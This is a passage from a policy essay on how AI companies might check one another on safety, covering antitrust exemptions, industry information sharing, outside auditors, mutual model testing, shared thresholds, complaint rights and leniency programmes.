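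The government has been even less receptive. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and an antitrust exemption. Others in the administration also distrust the request and see it as a way to keep newcomers out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Some senators, however, tried to add an exemption to a defence bill, according to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

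Companies may not need an antitrust waiver just to check each other. Miller writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests. For instance, the Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement and give the companies its view. In December 2024, the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors without replacing them. CEI, a free-market advocacy group, complained about this in comments to the agencies' inquiry into new guidelines. New guidelines that covered model testing would remove most of the companies' excuse for not testing each other's models.

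The car industry's record is a reason to prefer guidance to an exemption. Car makers, too, had legitimate reasons to meet, but they used some of their meetings to agree on small AdBlue tanks. A broad exemption for safety talks would make it harder to punish AI companies that did something similar.

### Information shared in private, and outside auditors

AI companies already exchange some safety information. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members then were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI and the Chinese developers were not members.

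A company that learns of a jailbreak from a competitor can block it within days, before many attackers know about it. But the Forum announced no disclosure deadline like Project Zero's, so users cannot find out whether a member ignored a warning. A private channel can also lead companies to raise complaints privately that they would otherwise have made public, as happens in the talks between drug companies.

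The six companies that signed the White House accord in September 2026 have also promised outside scrutiny. Reuters reported on 3 December that all six would hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before those standards are settled.

Auditors can see training records and security arrangements that competitors cannot. But they depend on the client's goodwill, and auditors that exposed corporate fraud often lost the client. Nothing announced so far would punish an AI company's auditor for missing a danger. METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, which removes one source of pressure, but it still needs them to grant it access.

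### Proposals for making companies check each other

The most modest proposal is to repeat the tests of 2025 regularly. Felstead wants developers to test each other's models in a standard way, because each company has blind spots that another might notice. Felstead also hopes that cooperation will give each company a stake in the others' high standards. But a stake in a rival's reputation can also discourage a company from criticizing it. Philip Morris and BAT buried their dispute over Barclay because each had a stake in the other's reputation.

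How well mutual testing works would depend largely on its design. Two companies that test only each other can trade favours, since each knows who will examine it next. If a government body assigned testers at random among six companies, a company would have a one-in-five chance of being tested next by the one it had just criticised. Companies would also need to test each other's models before release and be free to publish the results without the tested company's approval. Developers will resist giving a competitor early access. A government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute could avoid the need for that access by running the competitor's tests itself and returning only the results.

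OpenAI has proposed that all developers accept the same safety thresholds. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary on ai-today.org, a developer would have to show that its safeguards work before passing each threshold, starting with how well people can monitor the model. OpenAI also suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A common measure would help competitors notice when one of them is moving unusually fast. But each company would presumably calculate its own figures, as Mitsubishi did with running resistance, and OpenAI has left open where the thresholds should lie. The plaintiffs in the subscriber lawsuit would also probably call shared thresholds another agreement to slow down.

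Stronger complaint rights would cost less. The EU could state that any developer may complain under Article 89 and require the Commission to answer within a fixed time. California could require its emergency office to review reports from competitors. Companies could use these rights to raise their rivals' costs. Charging for failed allegations, as the British drug industry does, would discourage weak complaints, but also complaints based on honest suspicions. Refunding the charge for good-faith complaints about a risk to life would reduce that problem.

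Even with a generous right to complain about one another, developers would rarely report hazards they all share, so regulators would still have to look for those themselves, as Sweden's paid examiner does with drug promotion.

If AI companies secretly agreed to hide a shared hazard or not to compete on safety, existing EU and US leniency programmes would probably cover the agreement. A regulator could extend leniency to accidents at a single company by cutting penalties for developers that report their own incidents quickly.

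This works only if the penalties are large enough to be worth avoiding. A maximum penalty of $1 million means little to a company valued at more than $1 trillion, whereas Daimler's confession over diesel exhaust saved it hundreds of times that amount. Developers might also confess minor incidents to earn goodwill and keep quiet about serious ones. A regulator could limit this by withdrawing the discount from any company it later found had hidden something worse, but it would need its own access to the company's records to find out.
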